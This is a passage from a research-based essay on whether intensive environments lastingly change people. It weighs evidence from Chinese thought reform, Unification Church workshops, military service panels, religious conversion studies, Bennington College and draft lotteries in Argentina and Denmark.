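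Another man changed in stages. He came to regard his cell as "a sort of home" and gradually adopted his cellmates' definition of a crime, under which he had been a spy. Then he read in a newspaper that returning prisoners of war had gone to a mental hospital at Valley Forge. Fearing the same fate, he rewrote his confession to make it look harmless to Americans. The judge reacted with disgust, and the prisoner concluded that he had acted selfishly while claiming to serve the people. That crisis led him to re-examine his character much more deeply than any lecture had led him to. The evidence for this account is one man's memory of his own thoughts, told years later.

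Prisoners' personalities and past experiences also affected how easily they were influenced. Those prone to guilt about their privileges were easier to influence, and missionaries who lived better than their congregations usually had something to feel guilty about. Prisoners who had seen the Communists act brutally while consolidating power might never trust them again, whatever happened in the cell. Schein and colleagues suggested that a single act of brutality could almost "inoculate" a person against later persuasion.

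Robert Jay Lifton, a psychiatrist, interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese in Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955, soon after most of them had left the mainland. His book *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961) sorted the Westerners into the obviously confused, apparent converts and apparent resisters. He chose the word "apparent" because some resisters had been more deeply affected than they admitted. When Lifton got back in touch with most of the Westerners three or four years later, they had generally moved away from the Communist outlook, although many still felt the experience had taught them something about themselves. The main exception was a Jesuit he called Father Simon, who kept much of his sympathy for the new China.

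The Westerners' return to their old views fits both the overlay account and Schein's idea that new beliefs need support at home. But the former prisoners returned to the United States and Western Europe in the 1950s, when an American who praised Communist China could lose his job and his friends. The prisoner who worried about Valley Forge understood this before his release. Some of the later rejection of Communism may therefore have been compliance too, this time with expectations at home. Nobody had measured these people's beliefs before their arrest, and neither follow-up study had a comparison group of similar missionaries or students who had left China without going to prison.

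The CIA's *Book Review of Coercive Persuasion by Edgar H. Schein*, which also covered Lifton's book, found no evidence that scientists had played any significant part in designing thought reform. The methods had developed by trial and error from police practice and the needs of the Communist parties. The anonymous reviewer wrote that people still disagreed about how far prisoners accepted what they were taught. That was a fair summary in the early 1960s, and these interviews can't settle the disagreement.

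### How many workshop guests became members?

In the 1970s the argument about brainwashing moved from prisons to new religions, especially the Unification Church, which Sun Myung Moon had founded in Seoul in 1954. Outsiders called its followers Moonies. Western recruits were mostly young, middle-class and well educated. They gave up careers to sell flowers in the street and married partners whom Moon chose for them. Many parents could think of no explanation except mind control, and some paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children and hold them until they renounced the church.

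Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, studied the recruits with the church's cooperation. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, Barker (2011) recalls that a member asked whether she would do a study if the church gave her access. She spent about two years securing that access on her own terms, which included independent funding and a list of all British members from which to draw a random sample. She lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time, and her interviews usually lasted eight hours or more.

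She also kept a head count, which was simpler and turned out to be more important. Throughout 1979 she tracked everyone who agreed to attend a residential workshop in or near London, more than 1,000 people. Ninety per cent did not join, and most of those who joined left of their own accord within two years.

Sexton (1984), in *Tuna-fishing Messiah*, a review of Barker's book *The Making of a Moonie*, gives the result in more detail. Of those who got as far as a two-day workshop, 10 per cent joined for more than a week and 4 per cent were full-time members two years later. Per thousand guests, that is:

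$$1{,}000 \xrightarrow{\;10\%\;} 100 \xrightarrow{\;40\%\;} 40.$$

Other writers have reported that 8 per cent joined or that 5 per cent remained, or have described the original thousand as people recruiters stopped in the street. In Barker's own account, the thousand had already agreed to attend a residential workshop, so they were far more interested than the average passer-by. If 10 per cent joined and most of them left within two years, fewer than 5 per cent remained, which fits Sexton's figure of 4 per cent. The difference between 8 and 10 per cent probably comes from what each writer counts as joining, since a guest might promise to join, move in for a few days, or stay for months.

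A smaller uncertainty is whether all of the thousand attended. Barker has described them both as people who attended and as people who agreed to attend, and BRIN, a catalogue of British religious statistics, lists both attenders and applicants among the people she studied. If some never turned up, the rate among those who attended was a little higher than 10 per cent.

The choice of denominator matters much more than any of this. The last row below assumes that one in fifty of the people recruiters approached agreed to attend, which is an invented figure.

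| Starting group | Number who started | Full-time members two years later | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined for more than a week | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Workshop guests | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |
| People approached (invented) | 50,000 | 40 | 0.08% |

All three shares describe the same forty people. The first is useful to a parent whose daughter joined last month, and on these figures the daughter is more likely than not to leave within two years without being forcibly removed. The second is useful to someone who wants to know how dangerous it is to accept a workshop invitation. The third measures how efficient leafleting is as a way to recruit members.

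The American psychiatrist Marc Galanter followed 104 guests through a similar series of workshops at about the same time. After the first two days, 74 (71 per cent) left. About nine of the 30 who stayed eventually joined, which is about 30 per cent of those who stayed and 9 per cent of the original group. The overall rate is very close to Barker's, although the workshops took place in another country.

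A guest who stayed beyond the weekend was thus more than three times as likely to join as the average guest who arrived. The later workshops may have been persuasive, or the people who were never going to join may have left after the first weekend, which is the selection account. In Galanter's questionnaires, people who stayed for a long time and then left had accepted the group's beliefs about as much as those who joined, but they had stronger ties to people outside. Accepting the beliefs therefore seems not to have been enough to make someone a member, and friends at home may have kept some people from joining, much as Schein would have expected.

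Barker also found some differences between members and non-members. She asked people what ideal they had been pursuing when they met the church, and the answer that best distinguished members from non-members was that they were looking for "something" but didn't know what. Sexton reports that in most other respects British members resembled the British control group more than they resembled members in Europe or America.

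Barker could use that control group to see what kinds of people joined, but not to measure what the workshop had done to them. For that she would have needed a second group of equally interested applicants whom the church turned away at random. Two years later, some of them might have joined another demanding group, or gone back and joined the Unification Church anyway. If 1 per cent had ended up in a similar full-time commitment, the workshop would have accounted for about 3 of the 4 percentage points; if 4 per cent had, it would have accounted for none. Nobody ran this experiment, so the recruitment figures give only an upper limit on how many guests the workshops converted.

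Head counts of whole movements are even less reliable. Barker (2018), in *The Unification Church*, estimates that in the late 1970s and 1980s the church never had more than a few thousand members in the West, or more than a few hundred in Britain. Both the church and its opponents claimed far more, the church to look successful and its opponents to make it look threatening. People were also more likely to count converts than defectors. When Barker said on the radio that the church had fewer than 150 members in Britain, the chair of an anti-cult group protested that he knew of hundreds who had joined. Both claims could easily have been true, since many of those who joined may have left.

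### The dispute over brainwashing

Psychologists and psychiatrists were more likely to defend the idea of brainwashing, and sociologists to reject it, although Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, names exceptions on both sides. Margaret Singer, a clinical psychologist who had worked with returned prisoners from Korea, became the best-known defender. She argued that a group could brainwash recruits without physically confining them if it controlled their surroundings and exploited their need for affection and sense of guilt. In 1987 a board of the American Psychological Association rejected a report from a task force she had chaired, saying the report lacked scientific rigour, but the dispute continued.

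The sociologist James Richardson replied that defenders of the brainwashing theory had misread the studies of Chinese prisons. Schein and Lifton had found mostly compliance, which did not last, under conditions far worse than a recruitment weekend in a country house. He thought it odd to expect stronger effects from a church that let people leave. He also complained that the theory ignored what recruits wanted, since many were looking for a new way of life before they met the group.

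The first of these arguments is weaker than it looks. In Kelman's experiment, students who liked or trusted the speaker kept their new opinion longer than those who only needed his money. A workshop guest may think he has made friends, whereas a prisoner knows that his interrogator is an enemy. So a friendly group with no power to imprison anyone might change more minds than a jailer, at least while the friendships last.

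Critics of the theory also relied heavily on Barker's 90 per cent, which does refute the idea of a technique that nobody can resist. Opponents of cults had sometimes told parents nearly this, and deprogrammers had a financial interest in parents believing it. But Michael Langone, a psychologist who studied cults, and others on his side answered that no responsible person had claimed a 100 per cent success rate. They thought it remarkable that nearly 4 per cent of the guests were still members two years after a brief workshop. By their count, only about 1 per cent of the people at Billy Graham's evangelistic rallies came forward, and those who did went home to their jobs instead of becoming full-time missionaries.

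They are right that persuading one weekend visitor in 25 to give up everything and stay for two years would be a high success rate for an employer or a monastery. The comparison with Graham is unfair, though, because going to a stadium for an evening takes much less interest than agreeing to a residential workshop. The members who remained had also usually been through several longer workshops and then two years of communal life, so it is misleading to credit everything to the first weekend.

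There were also good reasons to object to the workshops without relying on a theory of mind control. According to Sexton, guests were never left alone, had no time to think, and received much insincere affection from hosts who withheld important facts about the church. Eighteen per cent of American members said they learned whose church it was only after joining. A person who has been deceived into a choice can still be capable of reversing it on learning the truth.

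Much of the evidence for brainwashing came from former members, and their accounts varied greatly with how researchers found them. Barker notes that people who had been deprogrammed gave much more hostile accounts of their movements than people who had left on their own. In an early survey of 426 former members by Flo Conway, Jim Siegelman and a colleague, 70 per cent had been deprogrammed and 44 per cent came from the Unification Church. Langone later surveyed 301 former members, of whom 13 per cent had been deprogrammed and 5 per cent came from that church. The first survey's picture of cults in general was therefore based largely on one church and on people whose families had removed them by force.

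Richardson argued that deprogrammers taught their clients to say they had been brainwashed. This is plausible because a successful deprogramming more or less means getting someone to accept that explanation, which also spares everyone some blame. But the voluntary leavers aren't a neutral sample either, since those who found it easiest to leave may have had the mildest experiences. Current members have an interest in saying they chose freely, and people's stories of joining and leaving become more selective over time. Barker's long interviews with members could be biased in the same ways, which is one reason her simple count of who came and who stayed has held up so well.

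Each side also accused the other of bias. Some sociologists, including Barker, went to conferences that the Unification Church paid for, and their colleagues argued publicly about whether they should. Academics testified for both sides in lawsuits. None of this changes the figures from the 1979 workshops. Barker's critics have generally accepted those figures but dispute what they mean.

Benjamin Zablocki, a sociologist who thought his colleagues had dismissed brainwashing too quickly, argued that people may join a group for ordinary reasons and that some are brainwashed later, when a long and intense period inside makes the thought of leaving almost unbearable. If he is right, the 90 per cent who never joined are irrelevant, because nobody had tried to brainwash them. Langone's side made a related point by comparison with a fishing net, which exists even if most fish swim through the holes.

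The defenders' most powerful example was Jonestown, the settlement in Guyana where more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died in 1978, most of them by poison. A low recruitment rate doesn't rule out extreme obedience among the people who remain. But the death toll doesn't measure how many people were persuaded to die. Barker reports that nearly 300 of the dead were under seventeen, that adults squirted cyanide down the throats of babies, and that several people were shot as they tried to escape into the jungle. The community had also rehearsed the ritual, so some may not have known that this time it was real.

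Zablocki's version is harder to test than the one it replaced. If a member stays for ten years and dreads leaving, the group may have changed him, or he may always have been the kind of person who would stay. He may also have no savings, no recent work experience and a spouse who would remain behind, which would make almost anyone hesitate to leave. The departures at least show that members could often overcome these obstacles. Most of Barker's joiners left within two years, and Barker later found that a large majority of the first cohort of children born into the Unification Church had also left. Those children had no earlier outlook to return to, so their leaving can't be explained by the church's failure to erase one.

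## Panel studies of soldiers, converts and students

In a panel study, researchers question the same people before an experience and again afterwards, sometimes for decades. This gives them a measurement of earlier beliefs, which Barker, Schein and Lifton lacked, so they don't have to rely on a convert's memory, which the conversion may have coloured. They also know what the people who dropped out were like at the start, which helps them allow for attrition.

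Most men become more reliable and less anxious in their early twenties whether or not they join the army, so researchers subtract the change in similar civilians:

$$\text{estimated effect} = \text{soldiers' change} - \text{civilians' change}.$$

This subtraction removes any fixed difference between the groups. If soldiers were already more aggressive at 18 and are more aggressive by the same amount at 20, the estimated effect is zero. The subtraction doesn't remove self-selection by people who were already changing. Suppose two boys give identical answers at 18, but one has been getting tougher for a year and likes the idea of the army for that reason. He would probably have kept getting tougher as a civilian, but the subtraction counts his extra toughness as an effect of the army.

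### Nine months in the German army

Germany drafted young men until 2011, but conscientious objectors could do civilian service instead, often in hospitals and old people's homes. This gave researchers a comparison group of men the same age who had also spent nine months in compulsory service. For *Military Training and Personality Trait Development* (2012), the psychologist Joshua Jackson, Thoemmes and colleagues tested young men's personalities at school and retested them over the next six years. Jackson thought the army was a good place to look for changes in traits that psychologists consider hard to change, because from morning to night "someone is actively working to break down anything that's individual about you" (Washington University in St. Louis, *Military service changes personality, makes vets less agreeable*, 2012).

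The questionnaires covered the "Big Five" traits: neuroticism (a tendency to worry), extraversion, openness to new experience, agreeableness (warmth and willingness to cooperate) and conscientiousness. Future soldiers already differed from the others at school. Schult and Sparfeldt (2015), in *Compulsory Military Service and Personality Development*, who later tried to repeat the study, give the original gap in agreeableness as 0.29 standard deviations, with gaps about half that size in neuroticism and openness. The future soldiers scored lower on all three. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread. On most traits, about two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average.)

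Jackson and colleagues then matched 241 soldiers with 628 civilians whose personalities had been similar at school. Two years after the first test, both groups had become less neurotic, more conscientious and more agreeable. The two groups had changed alike in everything except agreeableness, where Fradera (2012), in *Be all you can be*, gives the gains as 0.32 standard deviations for the civilians and 0.21 for the soldiers. The estimated effect of the army is therefore

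$$0.21 - 0.32 = -0.11.$$

This effect is small. If you picked one man at random from each matched group, the civilian would be more agreeable about 53 times in 100. The effect is also much smaller than the difference that existed before military service. The soldiers were on average slightly more agreeable than they had been at school, but they had gained less than the civilians, so headlines about the army making men less agreeable were easy to misread. Jackson concluded that normal growing up accounts for much of the maturity that armies advertise.

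The effect lasted, however. Jackson told Pacific Standard, for *How the Military Can Change Personalities, Slightly*, that one of the main questions had been whether recruits "snap back" to their original personality once they return to the real world. Some of the men answered two more questionnaires, and the soldiers were still less agreeable than the civilians about five years after training, when they were at university or in jobs. Compliance is a poor explanation for this, because the army was no longer supervising their behaviour. The result fits the replacement account better than the overlay account, although the army seems to have slowed a change that was already under way rather than reversed a settled trait.

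But the civilians were doing a different kind of service, and spending nine months helping old people to eat and wash may make a young man more agreeable. The difference between the groups could therefore come entirely from changes in the civilians. Jackson and colleagues could not tell whether something in the army held agreeableness down or whether soldiers missed experiences that raise it elsewhere. The men had also chosen which service to do, and matching them on earlier personality doesn't account for those who were already becoming less agreeable. Researchers can rule out that explanation only where chance decides who serves, as in a draft lottery.

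Schult and Sparfeldt failed to replicate the finding. They used a national household panel that had measured personality in 2005 and 2009, and which included 55 men who had done military service in between and 74 who had done civilian service. The men came from every part of Germany and every type of school, whereas Jackson's had all attended academic secondary schools in one state. Future soldiers were again less agreeable before serving, by 0.33 standard deviations. But agreeableness then rose slightly among the soldiers and fell slightly among those in civilian service, and neither change was statistically significant. Such a small sample could easily miss an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, so the study doesn't refute the original result. However, the difference between the groups was in the opposite direction, and the original result is now less well supported than the selection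 effect, which was almost the same size in both studies.

In a newer and larger panel, Heitz, Annen and Bleidorn found changes in different traits. Their study, *Personality Change Through Military Training in Switzerland*, compared 1,191 Swiss soldiers in an 18-week basic training with 441 civilians, weighted to make the groups comparable. During training, the soldiers gained more than the civilians in extraversion, conscientiousness, emotional stability and self-esteem. The two groups changed alike in the following months, so the soldiers apparently kept their extra gains.

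The two studies may be compatible, and they don't establish that training matures people. The Swiss study ended after 54 weeks, about eight months after training. Jackson's first retest came after two years, by which time civilians could have caught up in conscientiousness by starting jobs and degrees. Neither study can rule out that the soldiers' lead faded in this way. The Swiss study also had severe attrition, with only 288 of its original 1,632 participants answering the last questionnaire.

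Self-ratings can also mislead. A recruit who folds his blankets every morning can truthfully call himself tidy, even if he folds them only because a corporal inspects them. His standards may also change. *Mental Toughness of Australian Army Recruits Undertaking Basic Military Training* followed 315 recruits through 12 weeks of training, and those who finished rated themselves less mentally tough on average than they had in the first week. They may have been exhausted, or they may have begun to compare themselves with experienced soldiers. Twenty-one per cent of the recruits were delayed or discharged, but this attrition should if anything have raised the average. The study had no control group, which makes the decline hard to interpret.

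### Converts, and people who leave

Personality traits may be the wrong measure of resocialization. *Religious Conversion and Personality Change* (Paloutzian, Richardson and Rambo, 1999) reviewed the research and concluded that conversion leaves basic traits much as they were but can change a person's goals, values, attitudes, identity and sense of what matters most. (Richardson is the sociologist who had argued against the brainwashing theory.) A man who gives up drink and a career for his church may be just as shy and untidy as before. Likewise, we can infer very little from Jackson and colleagues' trait scores about whether the German army changed what the men thought of authority or violence.

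Later panels broadly support this. Bleidorn, Lenhausen and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological change before and after religious conversion and deconversion*, followed 181 people who became religious and 450 who stopped. Changes in personality were small. Around the time of conversion, converts became slightly less agreeable, less extraverted and less emotionally stable. Neither group showed a change in well-being. The clearest changes were in religious life. Those who left had begun to lose their beliefs and practices before they stopped identifying as religious, and went on losing them afterwards.

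As conversion approached, the converts prayed more and went to more services, but their belief in God did not increase. Perhaps people start to live as members first and come to believe later, if at all, much as Schein's prisoner confessed before he came to accept his guilt. Or many of the converts may already have believed in God and lacked only a congregation. In either case, a researcher who first met them on the day they joined would have missed much of the change and perhaps credited the church with beliefs they already held.

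Stronge, Bulbulia and colleagues (2020), in *Religion and the Development of Character*, also examined New Zealanders' personalities before and after conversion and deconversion. They found raised neuroticism around conversion. One explanation, offered on Patheos, a website about religion, is that joining a religion might isolate people in a country where about half the population has none. But anxious people may also be more likely to seek out a church.

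PsyPost describes a study with more encouraging results. It began in 2009 with 455 Chinese participants who were not Christians, 46 of whom had converted by 2012. Neither personality nor values at the start predicted who would convert. The converts' anxiety and stress fell, and they came to put more weight on being helpful, honest and forgiving. Churches teach these values, so this is some evidence that a religion can resocialize people who continue to live at home. However, there were only 46 converts, and they may have reported these values partly because they knew Christians were expected to hold them.

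People who leave a religion offer a test in the opposite direction. Many grew up in it, so they are trying to replace an early and lengthy socialization, usually without any institution to help. *Religious residue* (Van Tongeren, DeWall and colleagues, 2021) compared currently, formerly and never religious people in the United States, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Hong Kong. The former believers tended to fall between the other two groups in how they thought, felt and behaved, a position Daryl Van Tongeren calls a "psychological middle ground" in the John Templeton Foundation's *Here's How Religion Imprints Us Even When We Walk Away*. Their moral attitudes were closer to those of believers than to those of people who had never believed.

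The residue extends beyond morals. In *No Longer Religious, but Still Spending Money Religiously*, DeWall and Van Tongeren found across three studies with 2,214 participants in all that former believers still liked religious products more than people who had never been religious did. Van Tongeren, Brady and colleagues (2024), in *To Hell With the Devil*, studied negative religious beliefs that linger in people who no longer call themselves religious, some of whom may still be a little afraid of hell.

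These findings look like overlay, with the first learning still present beneath the second, but an average in the middle has other explanations. Suppose believers average 8 out of 10 on some value, people who were never religious average 4, and former believers average 6. Each former believer may have kept half of the difference. Or half of them may have kept all of it and the other half none. Or they may have averaged 6 all along and left because they had never been very devout, in which case their score is not a remnant of stronger belief. Only measuring the same people repeatedly can distinguish these possibilities.

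There is some evidence of that kind on volunteering. People who lost their religion were more likely to keep volunteering than to stop, which the researchers took as support for residue. Young, who described the work for the British Psychological Society, noted that many non-religious people volunteer too. Someone who has run a food bank for ten years may keep going after losing her faith because she saw herself as a volunteer as much as a Methodist, and because her friends there expect her.

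### Bennington College after fifty years

The best-known panel study of lasting attitude change followed students at Bennington, a new women's college in Vermont where the social psychologist Theodore Newcomb taught in the 1930s. Most of the students came from wealthy, conservative families, while many of their teachers supported Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. Bennington partly resembled a total institution because the students lived together on a remote campus, but they went home for the holidays and could leave when they liked.

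Newcomb reported the first results in *Personality and Social Change* (1943). Before the 1936 presidential election, 62 per cent of first-year students preferred the Republican, Alf Landon, compared with 15 per cent of third- and fourth-year students. The older students' parents mostly favoured Landon too, so the older students hadn't come from more liberal homes. Newcomb also followed individual women through college and found the same shift to the left.

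He thought the reason was largely social. The most admired students tended to be liberal, and a newcomer who wanted to belong learned which opinions would help her fit in. Women who stayed conservative had often remained close to their families or took little part in college life. In Kelman's terms this is identification, so the women's liberal views should have faded once they graduated and no longer cared what the student leaders thought.

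The women's shift to the left at college mostly lasted. When Newcomb and his colleagues returned to them about 25 years later, around 60 per cent had preferred Kennedy to Nixon in 1960, roughly twice the share he would have expected among women of their background. Newcomb then joined Duane Alwin and Ronald Cohen for a third round. According to their grant proposal, reproduced in the research grants database Grantome, they planned to interview about 400 of the women by telephone and link the results to their answers from the 1930s and 1960s. *Political Attitudes over the Life Span* (1991) reported that 73 per cent of the women had preferred Walter Mondale to Ronald Reagan in 1984, against about a quarter of American women of similar age and education.

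The Bennington result is more impressive because people whose politics change usually become more conservative. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Contrary to folk wisdom, political beliefs stable over time* describes a panel of 935 Americans whom researchers first questioned as high-school students in 1965 and last questioned in 1997. Three-quarters kept much the same politics throughout, and four-fifths of the rest became more conservative. The Bennington women would have had to move left, or stay where they were, to vote as they did in 1984.

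Newcomb argued that the women kept their new views because they had married men and made friends who agreed with them, so the social confirmation that began at college continued. Schein's idea of refreezing would predict this, and the women's politics did tend to match those of their husbands and friends.

The match doesn't establish that the husbands influenced their wives' views. A woman who was a convinced liberal at 22 was unlikely to marry a man who found her opinions ridiculous, and she would have had liberal friends at 45 even if friends had no influence on her. She may also have changed her husband's politics. It would help to compare women who were equally liberal at graduation but married either conservatives or liberals, though those who married conservatives may have held their views less firmly in ways a questionnaire didn't pick up. Because the interviews were decades apart,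 they also can't show whether a woman's politics changed before or after her marriage. A better test would be to follow women who lost a spouse or moved to a mostly Republican town for reasons unrelated to politics, and interview them again a few years later. If their views stayed the same, those views didn't depend on the people around them.

Conditions at Bennington also favored late training. The women were there for up to four years, at an age when the impressionable-years hypothesis says attitudes are still easy to change, and Roosevelt stayed popular for the rest of their youth. Other colleges may not change people as much, and a change in politics may not come with a change in character. A 2025 study of educational mobility, covered in PsyPost's *Personality stays mostly the same after moving up in social class*, found that university changed students' core traits little. The researchers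 couldn't compare different kinds of university, so a small and unusual place like Bennington could still be an exception.

### How often adults change for good

Knowing how much adults change in ordinary life helps us judge whether any of these changes is large. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) examined 183 questions about opinions and social habits from the US General Social Survey. Each person answered three times over four years.

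They set two models against each other. In the active updating model, something changes a person's mind and the new view becomes the starting point for the next answer. In the settled dispositions model, answers only vary around a fixed personal baseline, so an answer that is off in one direction doesn't make the next one more likely to be. Kiley and Vaisey combined the two in one equation, where $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ are someone's three answers and $E(y_3)$ is the best prediction of the last:

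$$E(y_3) = \alpha + \beta\,[\varphi\, y_2 + (1-\varphi)\, y_1].$$

Here $\alpha$ is a constant, $\beta$ measures how predictable people are and $\varphi$ is the weight on the more recent answer. If opinions are settled, an answer from four years ago is as informative as one from two years ago, and $\varphi$ is 0.5. If people update their opinions, the older answer becomes useless and $\varphi$ approaches 1.

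For most questions, $\varphi$ was between 0.5 and 0.6, and for 40 per cent there was no evidence of updating. In one of Kiley and Vaisey's examples, 2,259 people were asked three times whether abortion should be legal after rape, and 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of these changes came from one-off answers, about half of the 257, or 129 people, should have repeated their second answer at the third interview, because the first answer was as likely as the second to be the odd one out. In fact 147 did, so Kiley and Vaisey counted 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, as having changed for good.

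That count is probably a bit low. Real changers would all repeat their new answer, and the blips would supply only half of the remainder, which gives about 37 real changers. This is still under 2 per cent, on a question with more updating than most.

Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, reached a similar result with a different statistical method. They analysed 536 combinations of question and panel. The settled model fitted better in 71 per cent of them, and the updating model in 16 per cent. The exceptions, where changes lasted, included church attendance, going to bars and owning a gun. A gun remains in the house until someone gets rid of it, and a congregation notices when a member stops coming. Views on gay rights also changed lastingly in these years, while the country was debating them. Some other opinions updated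 mainly or only among people under 30.

Philipp Lersch objected that four years is too short to catch the effects of events such as marriage or parenthood. In *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), he used six longer panels and 428 measures and found lasting change, though it was small compared with the stable differences between people. The two sides have since moved closer. In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues examined 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries and concluded that change within a person is common but usually small. They argued that the earlier dispute had focused too much on whether people change and too little on how much.

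The gap of 47 percentage points in presidential preference between Bennington's younger and older students is far larger than anything in the General Social Survey, although presidential preference is easier to change than most convictions. The German soldiers' shortfall of a tenth of a standard deviation is unremarkable by the same standard. The converts fall in between, with large changes in religious practice and small ones in temperament. The survey results also make Newcomb's explanation more believable, since the habits that changed for good were often ones that other people help to maintain.

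Intensive training could still change people more than the base rate suggests. Very few people in a general survey join an army or a demanding religion between interviews, so even a large effect on them would barely change the average. The General Social Survey also samples people in ordinary households, which excludes recruits in barracks, prisoners and monks.

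## Draft lotteries and a trial in army barracks

The panel studies of German and Swiss soldiers couldn't rule out that the men who joined the army were already changing, but a draft lottery can. When an army needs only some of the available men, the state can give each man a random number and call up everyone on one side of a cut-off. Chance decides which side a man falls on, so any difference between the two groups thirty years later is probably due to the lottery.

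The intention-to-treat effect here is the effect of a call-up. Some men with call-up numbers never serve, because they fail the medical, obtain an exemption or refuse to go. Unlike the control group in the prison example, some men with safe numbers serve anyway, as volunteers. To estimate the effect of serving, researchers therefore divide the effect of a call-up by the difference it made to the share who served:

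$$\text{effect of serving} = \frac{Y_{\text{called}} - Y_{\text{not called}}}{S_{\text{called}} - S_{\text{not called}}}$$

Here $Y$ is a group's average outcome and $S$ is the share of the group who served. Suppose half of the men with call-up numbers serve, and 10 per cent of the others volunteer. If the men with call-up numbers score 0.1 standard deviations higher on patriotism, the estimated effect of serving is 0.1 divided by the 0.4 difference in the share who served, or 0.25 standard deviations.

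That estimate applies only to compliers, meaning men who serve if the lottery requires it and otherwise do not. Men who would volunteer regardless of the lottery, or who would dodge the draft if called, might react to the army differently.

### Argentina

Argentina conscripted young men from 1902 to 1994. Each year, officials publicly drew a number between 1 and 1,000 for every combination of the last three digits of the national identity number. The government later announced a cut-off, and men whose numbers were above it had to serve unless they were unfit or exempt. Service normally lasted a year, or up to two in the navy. After one to three months of basic training, a conscript did whatever his unit needed, such as repairing trucks or cleaning.

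For *The Long-Term Effect of Military Conscription on Personality and Beliefs* (2020), Ertola Navajas, López Villalba and colleagues emailed a survey invitation that didn't mention conscription to about 19,000 men born between 1958 and 1976. The 1,133 men who completed the survey gave the last three digits of their national ID numbers to enter a raffle for a smartphone, and the researchers used those digits to look up their draft lottery numbers. A call-up number had raised a man's chance of serving by about 39 percentage points.

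Between 24 and 42 years after reaching conscription age, the men who had served because of the lottery scored 0.34 standard deviations closer to a military outlook on an index of five personality traits, and 0.38 closer on an index of five beliefs. About 7 per cent of the men with safe lottery numbers accepted coups against elected governments, and service raised acceptance by 18 percentage points. Service also raised support for the right to bear arms by 15 points and for compulsory military service by 17.

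Ertola Navajas and colleagues call this a military mindset and describe the former conscripts as more disciplined and more authoritarian. Their estimates only partly support that description. Six of the ten effects were statistically significant, but the effect on authoritarianism was not, and the effect on discipline was close to zero. After a year in the army, men were more willing to accept a coup but no more disciplined, which would be odd if the army had simply remade their character. The changes in belief were more striking than those in temperament, much as religious converts tend to change their goals and values more than their basic traits.

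In *Nation-Building Through Military Service* (2023), Ronconi and Ramos-Toro surveyed 3,086 Argentine men born between 1944 and 1975. Serving as a conscript raised an index of national pride and attachment by 0.23 standard deviations. Its effect on an index of civic values, which covered voting, tax evasion and taking the law into one's own hands, was only 0.02, indistinguishable from zero.

They also felt closer to other Argentines. Men with safe lottery numbers said on average that about four out of ten compatriots resembled them in the most important things, and service raised that average by 0.65. Service also made men less likely to object to indigenous neighbours. This is hard to reconcile with Ertola Navajas and colleagues' finding that conscripts were less tolerant. The questions differed enough that the results could both be true, but "military mindset" is probably too simple a description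 of how service changed these men.

Neither selection nor compliance easily explains the Argentine results, because chance determined who was called up and the army had stopped supervising these men decades earlier. Ronconi and Ramos-Toro suggest that the men may have maintained their new values by talking about them. Service raised the share who discussed the lessons of conscription at least occasionally by 17 percentage points. Such discussion resembles the social confirmation that Schein and Newcomb thought necessary, although former soldiers may also just have more to say about the army.

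### Denmark

Denmark has run a conscription lottery since 1849. Men take a medical examination and an intelligence test soon after turning 18, and those who are fit draw a number. In *Does universal conscription impose a civic penalty?*, Jakobsen and Serritzlew (2026) studied men from the draw in the first half of 2000, when about half of those who took part received a call-up. The conscripts lived in barracks under military discipline and served for nine months on average.

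In 2015, interviewers telephoned 1,101 of the men and asked about conscription only at the end. Being called up had no clear effect on national attachment, willingness to serve society, preference for a collective outlook over an individual one, trust in institutions or trust in other people. All five estimates were smaller than 0.1 standard deviations.

The call-up did seem to affect two other outcomes, raising interest in politics by 0.17 standard deviations and lowering the importance men gave to teaching children obedience and respect for authority by 0.18. With ten outcomes to test, one or two might look significant by chance. After a correction for this, the result for political interest remained significant, while the one for obedience fell just short of significance.

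Jakobsen and Serritzlew suggest that a man may take more interest in a political system once it has required him to serve. Men with call-up numbers were also somewhat more likely to support the Liberal Alliance, which wanted service to be voluntary, and less likely to support the Danish People's Party, which favoured conscription. These party differences could be due to chance, but if they are real, service made some Danish conscripts less keen on conscription, the opposite of its effect in Argentina.

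Nobody had asked these men the same questions at discharge, so it is unclear whether the army changed them for a few years or never changed them much.

### Why the results differ

Part of the apparent clash arises because the headline Argentine figures are effects of serving, while the main Danish figures are effects of being called up. The table gives both effects where possible, in standard deviations. The Argentine call-up figures are the effects of serving multiplied by 0.39, which is how much a call-up raised the share who served.

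| Country and outcome | Effect of a call-up | Effect of serving |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina, military beliefs | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Argentina, military personality | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Argentina, national values | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Denmark, national attachment | slightly negative, not significant | no estimate |
| Denmark, political interest | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Denmark, obedience in children | −0.18 | −0.40 |

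In these terms, the Argentine effects are no larger than the two that stood out in Denmark. Jakobsen and Serritzlew designed their survey to detect call-up effects of at least 0.15. With about 550 men in each group, chance can move an estimate by roughly 0.12 in either direction. Their result for national attachment is therefore evidence against an effect as large as the Argentine 0.09, but doesn't firmly rule it out.

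The surveys also asked about different things. The largest Argentine effects concerned coups, guns and conscription, which the Danish interviewers didn't ask about directly. The closest match is national attachment. Attitudes to authority are another partial match, but the Danish question was about raising children, and the Argentine effect on authoritarianism wasn't significant. So the evidence that conscription made Argentines more authoritarian and Danes less so is weaker than it first appears.

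Response rates are a more serious worry for Argentina, where only 6 per cent of the men whom Ertola Navajas and colleagues emailed completed the survey, compared with about 32 per cent in Denmark. A low response rate doesn't by itself bias a lottery study, because men on both sides of the cut-off may be equally likely to respond. In the Argentine sample, 48.7 per cent had call-up numbers, close to the 47.7 per cent in the population, and men with and without these numbers had mostly similar parents.

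However, the sample could contain the right number of conscripts and still exaggerate the army's effect if those with fond memories of service were more willing to reply than those who hated it. This is less likely because the invitation didn't mention conscription. Ronconi and Ramos-Toro's separate survey also provides some reassurance that Argentine service had lasting effects, though it measured other attitudes.

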